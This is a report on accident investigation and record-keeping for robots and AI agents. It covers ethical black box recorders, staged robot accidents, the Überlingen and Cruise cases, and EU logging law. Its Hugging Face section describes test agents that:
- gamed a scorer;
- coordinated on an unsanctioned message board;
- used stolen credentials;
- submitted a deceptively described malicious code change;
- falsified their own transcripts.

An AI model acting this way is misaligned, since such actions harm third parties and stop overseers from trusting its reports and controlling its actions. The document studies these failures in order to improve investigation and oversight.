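The two actuator fields help investigators work out causes by showing whether an order took effect. If an interlock stops the cart, the log shows the demanded wheel movement but no actual movement. The draft has no field for the robot's location, although the 2020 list for Pepper included one. Unless the maker had added one, investigators would have to calculate the cart's path from a known starting point and the wheel angles to find out whether it had entered the worker's zone.

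The decision field can hold an entry such as code 20 with the reason "obstacle detected". A rule-based robot's program can record the rule that applied. A language model would have to generate the reason, which raises the faithfulness problems that Young and others measured.

Winfield and colleagues propose recording motor and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds and camera images every 10 seconds. These rates would suit a small, slow robot better than a warehouse cart. A cart moving at 2 metres per second would travel 4 metres between motor readings and 20 metres between images, so the whole accident could fall between two entries.

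When the memory is full, the newest record replaces the oldest. The draft's sample image takes 307,200 bytes, and storing images as hexadecimal text doubles their size. One image every 10 seconds would fill about 5.3 gigabytes a day, so a 32-gigabyte memory would hold roughly six days of images. If the robot went back to work after an accident, new records would overwrite the evidence unless someone copied the log within that time.

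The checksum that Winfield and colleagues specify is non-cryptographic, so anyone who changed an entry could calculate a matching one. It would reveal accidental damage but not tampering. To detect tampering, the recorder would need signatures or hash chains like those in the blockchain recorders described earlier, but it would not need a blockchain.

Records also have no sequence number, which would show their order when a timestamp is wrong. In the draft's sample log, a user's "Run" command appears between entries timed at 08:40:38 and 08:40:40, but it has the same timestamp as an earlier "Halt" command, 08:40:27.100. This is probably a copying mistake, but if it occurred in a real log, an investigator who sorted the entries by time could not tell whether the user had last told the robot to stop or to go.

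### What the prototypes showed

Winfield began with a recorder for the e-puck, a small wheeled robot, and described it in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021). The recorder logged two motors, eight infrared sensors, the battery level and a decision code. He wanted one program for any robot, but found that the list of fields and the function that fetches the data had to be specific to each model. The e-pucks were locked in the laboratory during the pandemic, so he turned to a robot simulator to test the program (Robohub, *Back to Robot Coding part 3*, 2021). The project later built and tested a recorder for another robot, MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022).

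The e-puck work also showed that a decision code such as 2 could mean "turn left" on one robot and something else on another, or even on the same robot in a different job. The draft standard leaves the numbering to manufacturers and operators, so an operator that keeps the log but loses the list of codes can't tell what the robot decided.

Data flows only one way, from the robot to the recorder, so that a fault in the recorder cannot affect the robot. Winfield and colleagues also hope that a robot could use its log to answer a user who asks, "Why did you just do that?" They acknowledge that this would break the one-way rule, since the robot would have to read from its own recorder. A separate program could answer the question from a copy of the log without exposing the robot to recorder faults.

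### Staging an accident

RoboTIPS, a British research project, tested recorders by staging accidents with volunteers and having other volunteers investigate them. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) sets out the plan for the first scenario. An elderly woman lives with a robot that should call for help if she falls. A neighbour finds her on the floor, and the robot has raised no alarm.

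In their 2020 paper, Winfield and colleagues had already worked through a fictional inquiry into this accident. The invented log shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub and that its camera and navigation sensors produced bad data. According to the interviews, a cleaner had wiped the robot with disinfectant every week, which had almost certainly damaged the sensors. The woman had also forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet.

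The investigators in the example draw a why-because graph, which links each event to the events and omissions without which it would not have happened. They conclude that the robot didn't cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm. The graph also shows that the bracelet would have made no difference, because it too relied on the hub. The damaged sensors raise the same problem under the but-for test as the cart and the arm, since the lost connection would have blocked the alarm even if the sensors had worked. The recommendations sensibly cover both the sensors and the connection.

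*A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022), a post on Winfield's blog, describes a pilot investigation of a staged accident that RoboTIPS ran with a real Pepper robot in April 2022. Five colleagues played the resident, the neighbour, a paramedic, the cleaner and the housing manager. Only the "resident" knew the whole story. Two Oxford researchers who knew nothing about the accident inspected the scene and the robot, read the log and interviewed all five. Winfield says they correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident, but he withheld the details so the team could reuse the scenario. RoboTIPS (2025) reports the same success for the full run in July 2022, which had five volunteers and two investigators who were experts in accident investigation and robot safety.

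The second scenario, in June 2023, concerned a girl's unhealthy attachment to a robotic dog whose behaviour had changed because of a software virus. For ethical and practical reasons, the team staged only the investigation and not the psychological harm. The investigators identified the cause of the dog's behaviour from the testimony and the log.

### The exoskeleton accident

The third staged accident has the fullest published account, *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024). The scenario is set in a warehouse, where a worker called Paul wears a powered suit to lift boxes. He argues with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul ignores his manager's advice to take a break and carries on alone. A box then falls on his face, and another supervisor finds him unconscious.

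Volunteers acted this out in February 2024 without learning lines, and only the person playing Paul knew the full scenario. The suit's recorder sent 12 values a second to a laptop: the position, torque and temperature of each elbow, and six readings and decisions based on electrical signals from the arm muscles. A minor fault that day prevented the recorder from capturing the muscle signals. Carl Macrae, an accident investigation specialist, and a co-investigator arrived afterwards. They inspected the scene, interviewed Paul, Mike, the second supervisor, the manager, the paramedic and a manufacturer's representative, and then read the log.

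| Question | What the log showed | What the interviews added |
|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | No arm movement by the suit, but no muscle signals either | An argument and physical contact; Paul denied pushing |
| Why did the box fall? | Every value dropped to zero | Paul said the suit stopped responding; the manager suspected his nerves |
| Why was Paul alone? | Nothing | He ignored advice and broke a safety rule |

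The log mattered most for the second question. Without it, the manager's theory that an upset worker had lost control of his suit might have been accepted, which is the kind of misplaced blame Elish describes. The investigators concluded with high confidence that the suit had lost power, and they were correct, because the team had deliberately disconnected it.

Two details weaken this success. For safety, the team cut the power when Paul was not moving a box, but the investigators found that the suit had failed while he was lifting one. Their finding matches the script, so they presumably took the timing from the testimony rather than the machine. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss, but later acknowledge that a broken recorder could produce them too. They recommend adding a heartbeat, a regular entry confirming that the robot has power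 and is working.

The investigators could not determine whether Paul pushed Mike. Winfield and colleagues describe their confidence about that incident as "low" in one version of their paper and "reasonable" in another. Both words are judgments, since nobody measured confidence.

In the debriefing, the investigators said the data was hard to interpret and asked for graphs and a way to play it back. They also wished they had read the log before the interviews so they could have asked more specific questions. But they saw a risk in reading it first, because a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened. One solution would be to take each witness's account first, read the log, and then question the witnesses again.

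The trials were too small to measure how much the recorder helped. The pilot and the two enacted accidents had two investigators each, and RoboTIPS reported no comparison with investigators who had only the testimony. To measure the effect, researchers could give the same staged accident to several dozen teams, withhold the log from half of them, and count the correct findings. The investigators in these trials had to determine what happened, why, and how to prevent it, but not who should pay.

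### Adding a second robot

Each of these accidents involved one robot. In the warehouse, investigators would have to combine the logs of the cart and the arm, and the draft standard provides only part of what they would need:

| Need | In the draft | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identifiers | Name and manufacturer; serial number optional | A unique identity in every entry, and a common number for each task |
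| Comparable clocks | The robot's time beside its recorder's time | A comparison with other machines' clocks, and the possible error |
| Messages between machines | Text commands and replies, both optional | Sender, recipient, message number and receipt |
| Who assigned each task | Reason for a decision, optional | The person or agent that gave the order |

Investigators could use the two clocks to correct the cart's time against its recorder, but clocks drift, and the cart's recorder may still show a different time from the arm's. Winfield and colleagues allow up to 99 manufacturer-defined fields, so the makers of the cart and the arm could each add message numbers, but these would help only if both makers used the same numbers for the same messages. The person named as responsible for a robot may also have had nothing to do with the order it was following.

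The planner and the checker are programs without sensors or motors, so a standard for social robots doesn't cover them, but they need recorders as much as the machines do. A heartbeat would be especially useful for the checker, because it would show whether the checker was running normally and raised no objection or had been switched off by a technician.

Du and Chen's Audita, from August 2026, comes much closer to a recorder for several machines. Their main example resembles the warehouse, with a planner that directs a cart, an arm that receives a crate from the cart, and a checker that issues a halt. Du and Chen give human supervisors signing keys too, so the record could show that a particular manager had marked a delivery urgent. They also label an agent a "conduit" if it only passed on what it had received, which helps distinguish whoever gave a bad order from those who relayed it.

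Audita's message record and the black box's sensor record would complement each other. If the arm's camera captured the cart approaching, there would be no message between them for Audita to record, but the arm's recorder could have stored the image. An operator using both would need to include the same message numbers and a common time reference in each.

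## Investigations of real incidents

Investigators of a real accident, unlike investigators of a staged one, have no script to compare their findings with, and they may have to combine the records of many machines.

### Two aircraft and a controller

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided above Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, an automatic system that warns pilots of a possible collision. The units on two converging aircraft exchange signals so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other gets an instruction to descend. An air traffic controller in Zurich was also giving both crews instructions.

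Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation had legal authority to collect the evidence. For its 2004 report on the collision, it combined the flight data and cockpit voice recorders of both aircraft with radar data and recordings from air traffic control. Together they gave this sequence:

1. About 43 seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend.
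2. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.
3. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew continued to descend, and the controller repeated his instruction.
4. Both aircraft descended until they collided.

Any one of these records could have misled the investigators on its own. The Boeing's recorders show its crew correctly obeying TCAS, while the Tupolev's show its crew acting against it. The radio recording shows the controller giving an order that made sense as long as the Boeing stayed level. He didn't know what TCAS had advised because it sent its advice only to the cockpits.

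The Bureau found that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had followed him instead of TCAS. It also found underlying causes. The controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, an arrangement managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled a visual warning on his radar system. It had also disabled the main telephone lines, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him. The international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so even a perfect record of the crews' actions would not have settled which instruction they had a duty to follow.

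No microphone had recorded the control room, which left one gap in the evidence. The Bureau recommended recording background sound at controllers' workstations, as cockpit recorders already did for pilots.

The Bureau left questions of blame to others. A man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision blamed the controller, the person nearest to the accident, and killed him months before the Bureau published its account of the failures around the controller. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of Skyguide, the company that ran air traffic control in Zurich, of negligent homicide.

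### Video that regulators did not fully see

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

The taxi's cameras and logs captured the accident well enough for engineers to explain the second movement. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The software then directed the car to leave the traffic lane when the car should have stayed where it was.

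Cruise's staff had this evidence within hours. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the boards of Cruise and General Motors, and reported in 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met California's Department of Motor Vehicles on 3 October. In meetings with officials, Cruise's representatives played the video, or tried to, and relied on it to show the dragging, which they did not mention. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. Quinn Emanuel blamed bad leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive them.

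The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The financial penalties followed in 2024:

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information about the accident |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $1.5 million | Crash reports that left out the dragging |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 | A false report intended to influence a federal investigation, which Cruise admitted |

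The regulators needed a complete copy of the recording early on and a plain statement of what it showed. Signatures and hash chains would not have helped them, because nobody had altered the recording. In Cranefield and Oren's terms, the process broke down in the information phase, before the regulators knew there was a second movement to ask about.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, involved many more agents. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 found an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that OpenAI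 used only internally.

OpenAI invited two outside organisations to study the agents' behaviour: METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies mainly on a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each covering the actions and written reasoning of a single agent. Most of the transcripts are very long, often millions of tokens.

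The investigators matched messages with the agents that wrote and read them, which let them follow how the agents' goals changed. The first messages were mostly questions and requests for help. Many came from agents that OpenAI had unintentionally given tasks with no valid solution. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on the board were among those 198.

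The agents then began looking for a general way to trick the scorer, the program that would mark their work. They had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. Some agents hoped to learn how the scorer worked from data held by Hugging Face. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack.

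The agents were wrong about the scorer. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up any check of the transcripts, so the agents could have passed with answers they had already worked out. Investigators therefore needed to know what the agents believed, as well as what they did, to explain the attack.

Hugging Face's own evidence could not easily have revealed that belief, because the company could see what the intruders did on its servers but not their reasoning. In late July, Fortune (2026), drawing on the company's report, described the agents as looking for answers that would let them pass the test. When the investigators had the transcripts of 100 agents analysed, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' work. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 of them and finding solutions or other agents' work for about 30.

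The earlier account was therefore incomplete, but it had some basis. The newer figures are uncertain too, because a language model produced them and the investigators had no time to check them closely. A model's written reasoning can also omit what influenced a decision, as the experiments with planted hints showed.

### Following assignments through the board

One agent assigned hundreds of jobs to others. The agent that started the board had the same task but less budget left, so it sent this agent a file of notes and handed over the work. METR estimates that this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from roughly 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators took over. These estimates are rough because they combine two ways of deciding which messages counted as assignments.

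Agents often passed on parts of the jobs they received. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine (30%) had at some point received an assignment that led back to the coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

Neither figure measures responsibility for the attack. Most of the coordinator's assignments concerned ways to make cheating look legitimate, and it was not one of the main organisers of the attack on Hugging Face. If it had stopped, another agent might have taken over its work. Hundreds of agents attempted the same intrusion, so the but-for test might clear nearly all of them, as it clears the cart and the arm in the warehouse.

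Investigators could only partly trace how agents searched for Hugging Face credentials. On 9 July, the agent that founded the board asked whether anyone had credentials that would open a restricted dataset. The next day, another agent found some that people had left exposed on the internet and posted them. The investigators think a third agent had given it this task, because its reasoning mentioned a need to report back to that agent. They reached this conclusion after leaving OpenAI's premises, when they could no longer check the transcript.

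A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to the cheating or the attack, and none did. Many agents had acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. Some refused particular actions. When one agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering.

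OpenAI ran all of these agents, so nobody has to divide responsibility among them. Hugging Face can hold OpenAI to account as an organisation, the strategy Bovens described for public bodies. OpenAI still needs to know what each agent did to decide what to change in its training, tests and supervision.

### Gaps and false entries in the record

To test whether their transcripts were complete, the investigators drew random messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. At first, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of 15 sampled messages about the attack, they could trace only three to an agent in that set. OpenAI later found six of the 15 with a more detailed search. A larger test suggested that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

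OpenAI then supplied a broader set, which it chose by searching for agents that had used the board. This time, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 sampled messages, linked six more to an agent or its software, and could not explain the remaining one. Other investigators could use the same test whenever two parts of a system record the same events separately. For example, a regulator could pick 100 orders from the warehouse planner's log and look for each one in the machines' logs.

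Even the larger set had gaps. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because resets had erased recent entries, and a little communication took place outside the main board. In Du and Chen's simulations, Audita missed some of the responsibility when coordination went unrecorded, and the same could have happened here.

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end for each run but no times for individual actions. METR estimated the times of actions from moments when an agent saw the real time, and assumed that the steps in between took equally long. To test the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but one was about nine hours off. The test also over-represents parts of the transcripts where known times are close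 together.

These estimates are accurate enough for investigators to put the main stages of a four-day attack in order, but often not to determine which of two agents acted first within the same minute. To determine that, investigators would have to follow the messages between the agents, as in Lamport's method.

Agents had falsified at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%), adding false entries about the commands they ran or the results they received. They wanted to mislead the scorer, and the investigators found little sign that they were trying to deceive humans. All the examples were obvious, small-scale tests, but the investigators acknowledge that they may have missed subtler changes.

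OpenAI's technical report appears to contradict this finding, stating that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. One possible explanation is that the agents gave the system false information to store but never changed an entry after it was stored. If so, signed entries would not have exposed the deception. The reports do not establish whether this happened, and the outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

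The agents also had trouble trusting their own record, because anyone on the board could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted accidentally impersonating another. Some agents then began to sign their messages, and by the end of the day 19 had published keys and signed 429 messages. But nothing independent tied a key to a particular agent, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without verifying it.

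### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation. Fortune (2026) reports that the company limited the review to events between 7 and 13 July. METR gives the formal scope as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, so in practice the evidence covered one week. Agents had been using unsanctioned boards since May, and their attack on OpenAI's own systems continued until 19 July. The scope excluded both, along with the company's safeguards, its response and its plans to prevent a recurrence.

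Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits, although they had planned only two days. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could request data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. Because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model that drove the attack, they could not query it or use counterfactual replay to find out whether the attack would have happened without the coordinator or the impossible tasks.

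OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 passages, so the investigators paraphrased others. They say the company removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigators also faced a less visible constraint, because they needed to keep the company's cooperation. METR acknowledges that, while drafting and negotiating the text, it considered whether its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, though it stands by its conclusions. A public investigator with legal powers, like the German bureau after Überlingen, has much less reason to worry about being invited back.

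### An analyst that believed the suspects

No team could have read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were also built on Sol.

These analysts made ordinary mistakes. One left out a large amount of data from a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators didn't notice some errors for a while.

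They were also too ready to accept the attackers' point of view. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The first analyst did not clearly say that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first may have overstated the concern, because other agents on the board had approved the change, but their approval did not excuse the deception.

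METR found no case of Sol lying, but was not confident it would have noticed one. METR's anecdotes are therefore less certain than its counts of messages, though language models helped classify many of the messages too. Some of the errors might disappear with better instructions or a newer model. An investigator could also test an analyst beforehand by planting deceptive episodes in the transcripts and counting how many it reported correctly.

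### Warnings that did not reach the right people

The outside investigation did not examine why OpenAI failed to stop the agents earlier. OpenAI gives its own account, which lists several occasions when its staff had evidence of a problem:

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | No adequate response |
| 27 June | An alert that responders traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
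| 5 July | Evidence that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and replaced it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity on internal systems | Staff stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Much of the record that could have exposed the danger therefore existed before the attack, and some people had read parts of it. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or understand its significance when they dealt with the July compromise. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

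The two companies also took time to realise that they were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its investigation, and had found the name of an OpenAI server and the account on that outside service in its records. These shared details connected the two sets of records, much as message numbers would connect the logs of the cart and the arm. OpenAI (2026) made its agents' involvement public on 21 July.

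OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. It expects the responsible teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made the assessment itself, knowing what to look for. Its staff had also received a relevant alert on 27 June, so the rule about pausing may matter more than faster detection.

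### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

Knowing that agents joined the attack to learn about a scorer does not explain why the model was willing to attack anyone. METR has called for independent investigations that go back to the root cause. The Decoder describes two parts to the proposal:

- **Behaviour.** Investigators would establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether they deceived people or worked together. They would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.
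- **Origins.** Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and find out whether it emerged suddenly. They would then assess whether the developer's planned changes would reliably fix the cause.

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and the researchers would need deep access. A narrower inquiry, like METR's work on the Hugging Face incident, could provide basic facts sooner. That work covered much of the first part, but did not cover the second part or whether the agents would have gone further.

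OpenAI found some evidence of how the agents' behaviour originated by reviewing a training run that contributed to the research model. During the run, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they were not supposed to use, and serious unauthorised communication between them rose sharply. Training sometimes rewarded such behaviour. For example, one agent received a reward after copying a hidden reference program that it was supposed to recreate.

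These findings suggest that changes to training could reduce the risk. But the outside investigators had no mandate to check the findings, and a trend across a training run doesn't prove which rewards caused it. Researchers could test the explanation by training comparable models with and without the suspect rewards and giving both the same test. That could be expensive, which is one reason to decide who pays for such investigations before the next incident.

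### Missing, unread and undisclosed records

The three incidents involved different failures of the record, and each failure needs its own remedy:

| Incident | Who could examine the evidence | Main weakness | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen | A public investigator with legal powers | No sound recording from the control room | Record more |
| Cruise | The company, and at first regulators only in part | Cruise did not tell regulators about the dragging | Require full disclosure |
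| Hugging Face, before the attack | OpenAI's staff | Warnings did not lead to action | Give someone the duty and authority to act |
| Hugging Face, afterwards | OpenAI, and outsiders for six days | No times for individual actions, some false entries, and a narrow scope | Record more, protect the source, and widen access |

More logging would have done little to help the regulators in the Cruise case, and it might have made matters worse at OpenAI, where staff already had warnings they did not act on. A law forcing OpenAI to hand over every transcript would not have given investigators the times of individual actions, because the transcripts did not contain them. When an operator reviews its records after an accident, it should therefore ask whether anyone had recorded each fact that came out late, who had seen it, and whom they had told.

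The failures can also make each other harder to detect. Regulators who never receive a log can't tell whether it has gaps, and investigators who receive a selected sample may assume that undisclosed evidence was never recorded. The first 285 transcripts from OpenAI could have misled the investigators in this way if they had not tested how much of the board's activity the transcripts covered.

These cases can't show how much good records improve an investigation, because there is no comparison group. For example, no second team investigated the Überlingen collision without the cockpit recorders. Investigators also can't check their findings against a known correct account of what happened, so they may be confident in a report that is wrong.

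The cases are also not a fair sample. People write long reports about accidents that cause many deaths, attract publicity or leave plenty of evidence. An incident with no usable log may lead only to a short insurance claim, and one that nobody detects leads to no report. OpenAI chose to admit outsiders after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, and other companies may have had similar incidents without inviting anyone. The three cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents cause harm together or how often companies withhold records.

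Successive drafts of the outside report on Hugging Face provide the closest thing to a comparison between narrower and wider access to transcripts. After their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts and did not yet know that agents had successfully put false entries in their own transcripts. They discovered this on the third visit, with the fuller set. The wider access probably helped, but they also had two more days, faster use of the analysis model and a new search specifically for tampering.

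## What law requires and what current systems log

After the warehouse accident, investigators will find only the records that the law required the companies to keep and those their software stored anyway. If the warehouse is in the European Union, the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, and the Machinery Regulation, which sets safety requirements for machines, will both require records that bear on the accident. In October 2026, the relevant recording duties had not started under either law, so investigators of an accident that month would have depended largely on what the companies had chosen to keep.

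### Logging under the AI Act

The Act's logging duties apply to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as identifying people from biometric data. Others are high-risk because they work as a safety component in a product, such as a medical device, that is covered by a law listed in Annex I.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, so papers that describe them as already in force are out of date. Even after those dates, a maker that sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

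Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and major modifications, monitor the system after sale, and supervise it in use. But the Act sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

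For all other systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out. A maker could plausibly claim that a log with no field for approvals complies with the Act. Nian and colleagues showed that an auditor with such a log could not tell whether the cart was allowed into the occupied zone.

Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep its logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

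Both articles apply only to logs under the company's control. If the planner runs on its maker's servers, the operator may control none of the planner's logs and so have none to keep. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, warns deployers against relying on a supplier's logs, because a system often outlasts the contract with that supplier.

Six months is also short for an injury claim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives an injured person three years to sue, counted from when she knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. A company that keeps its logs only for the six-month minimum could delete them before the worker's lawyer asks for them.

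The Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Makers of high-risk systems must consider such misuse when they assess risks. But Article 12 does not mention messages between agents from different suppliers, and it does not require suppliers to use common identifiers or synchronise their clocks. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, but that agreement would not cover a cart and an arm that the operator bought separately.

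### Reports after a serious incident

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they occurred. A serious incident includes a death or serious harm to someone's health, so a broken arm might count and a bruise would not. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives these deadlines, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

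| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The provider must report sooner if it has already established a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can send an incomplete report and complete it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

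Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This rule would stop the cart's maker from quietly repairing the classifier while testing it. It might not stop the classifier from retraining itself that night as usual, since routine retraining is not part of an investigation, so the operator would be wise to save a copy immediately.

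Each provider reports on its own system. If the planner, the cart and the arm were all covered, the authority could receive three reports, each from a company with a reason to blame the other two. Article 73 does not assign anyone to combine them. The authority can ask providers for their logs under Article 21, which also helps if a report omits something important, as Cruise's crash reports did.

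The reporting duty in Article 73 still formally starts on 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But one of the postponed sections contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so providers will probably have little to report under Article 73 until those rules apply.

The Commission was also late with guidance on the details of the reports. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft and a reporting template for consultation, on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

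### A separate law for machines

The cart and the arm are machines, and the Omnibus changed which law covers the AI inside them. It moved the Machinery Regulation to a different part of Annex I, so Articles 12, 19, 26 and 73 will not apply directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

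The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on logging, log retention by providers and incident reports, but EUR-Lex's text of the Omnibus does not list Article 26 among those rules. A maker of warehouse robots will therefore have to meet some version of the six-month rule, but it is not yet certain that the operator will. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that follows occupational safety in Europe, notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

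The Machinery Regulation also has recording rules of its own, which apply to machines sold from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must design a machine so that it:

- collects evidence when someone intervenes in its software or changes it;
- can keep a log of such interventions, and of each version of its safety software uploaded after sale, for five years after the upload;
- can record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems and keep it for one year, if its control system is autonomous and has "self-evolving" behaviour.

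These rules come closer than Article 12 to what an accident investigator needs, but they leave gaps. Investigators could use a version log to identify which classifier the cart was running, but they could rerun it only if someone had kept a copy. It is also debatable whether a classifier that stopped learning before the sale counts as self-evolving. If it doesn't, the one-year rule would not cover its decision that the zone was empty.

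The planner may fall outside both laws. Under the Omnibus, software has no safety function if its maker intends it solely for purposes such as efficiency or automation, and a program that assigns jobs fits that description. But the legal definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure endangers people, so the worker's lawyer could argue that the planner is one. The checker is more clearly a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent injuries.

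The Machinery Regulation partly addresses the problem of several suppliers. When machines are arranged and controlled as an integral whole, it treats them as a single machine, and whoever assembled them takes on the manufacturer's duties. If the planner, cart and arm form such an assembly, the operator or its contractor may have to ensure that the whole meets the safety requirements. Each maker is responsible only for its own product if they are just separate machines in the same building.

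### Data storage in automated vehicles

Rules for road vehicles are more specific about what to record. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. The car must record each time the system turns on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or suffers a severe failure. Each entry includes the date, the time accurate to within one second and, where relevant, the reason.

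This record is designed to show whether the person or the system was driving. An event data recorder instead stores measurements such as speed from around the time of a crash. The EU's version of the event data recorder rule for cars and vans, on EUR-Lex, leaves out the vehicle's identification number, its location, and the date and time. An investigator who wants to know both how fast a car was going and who was in control would need to match the two records.

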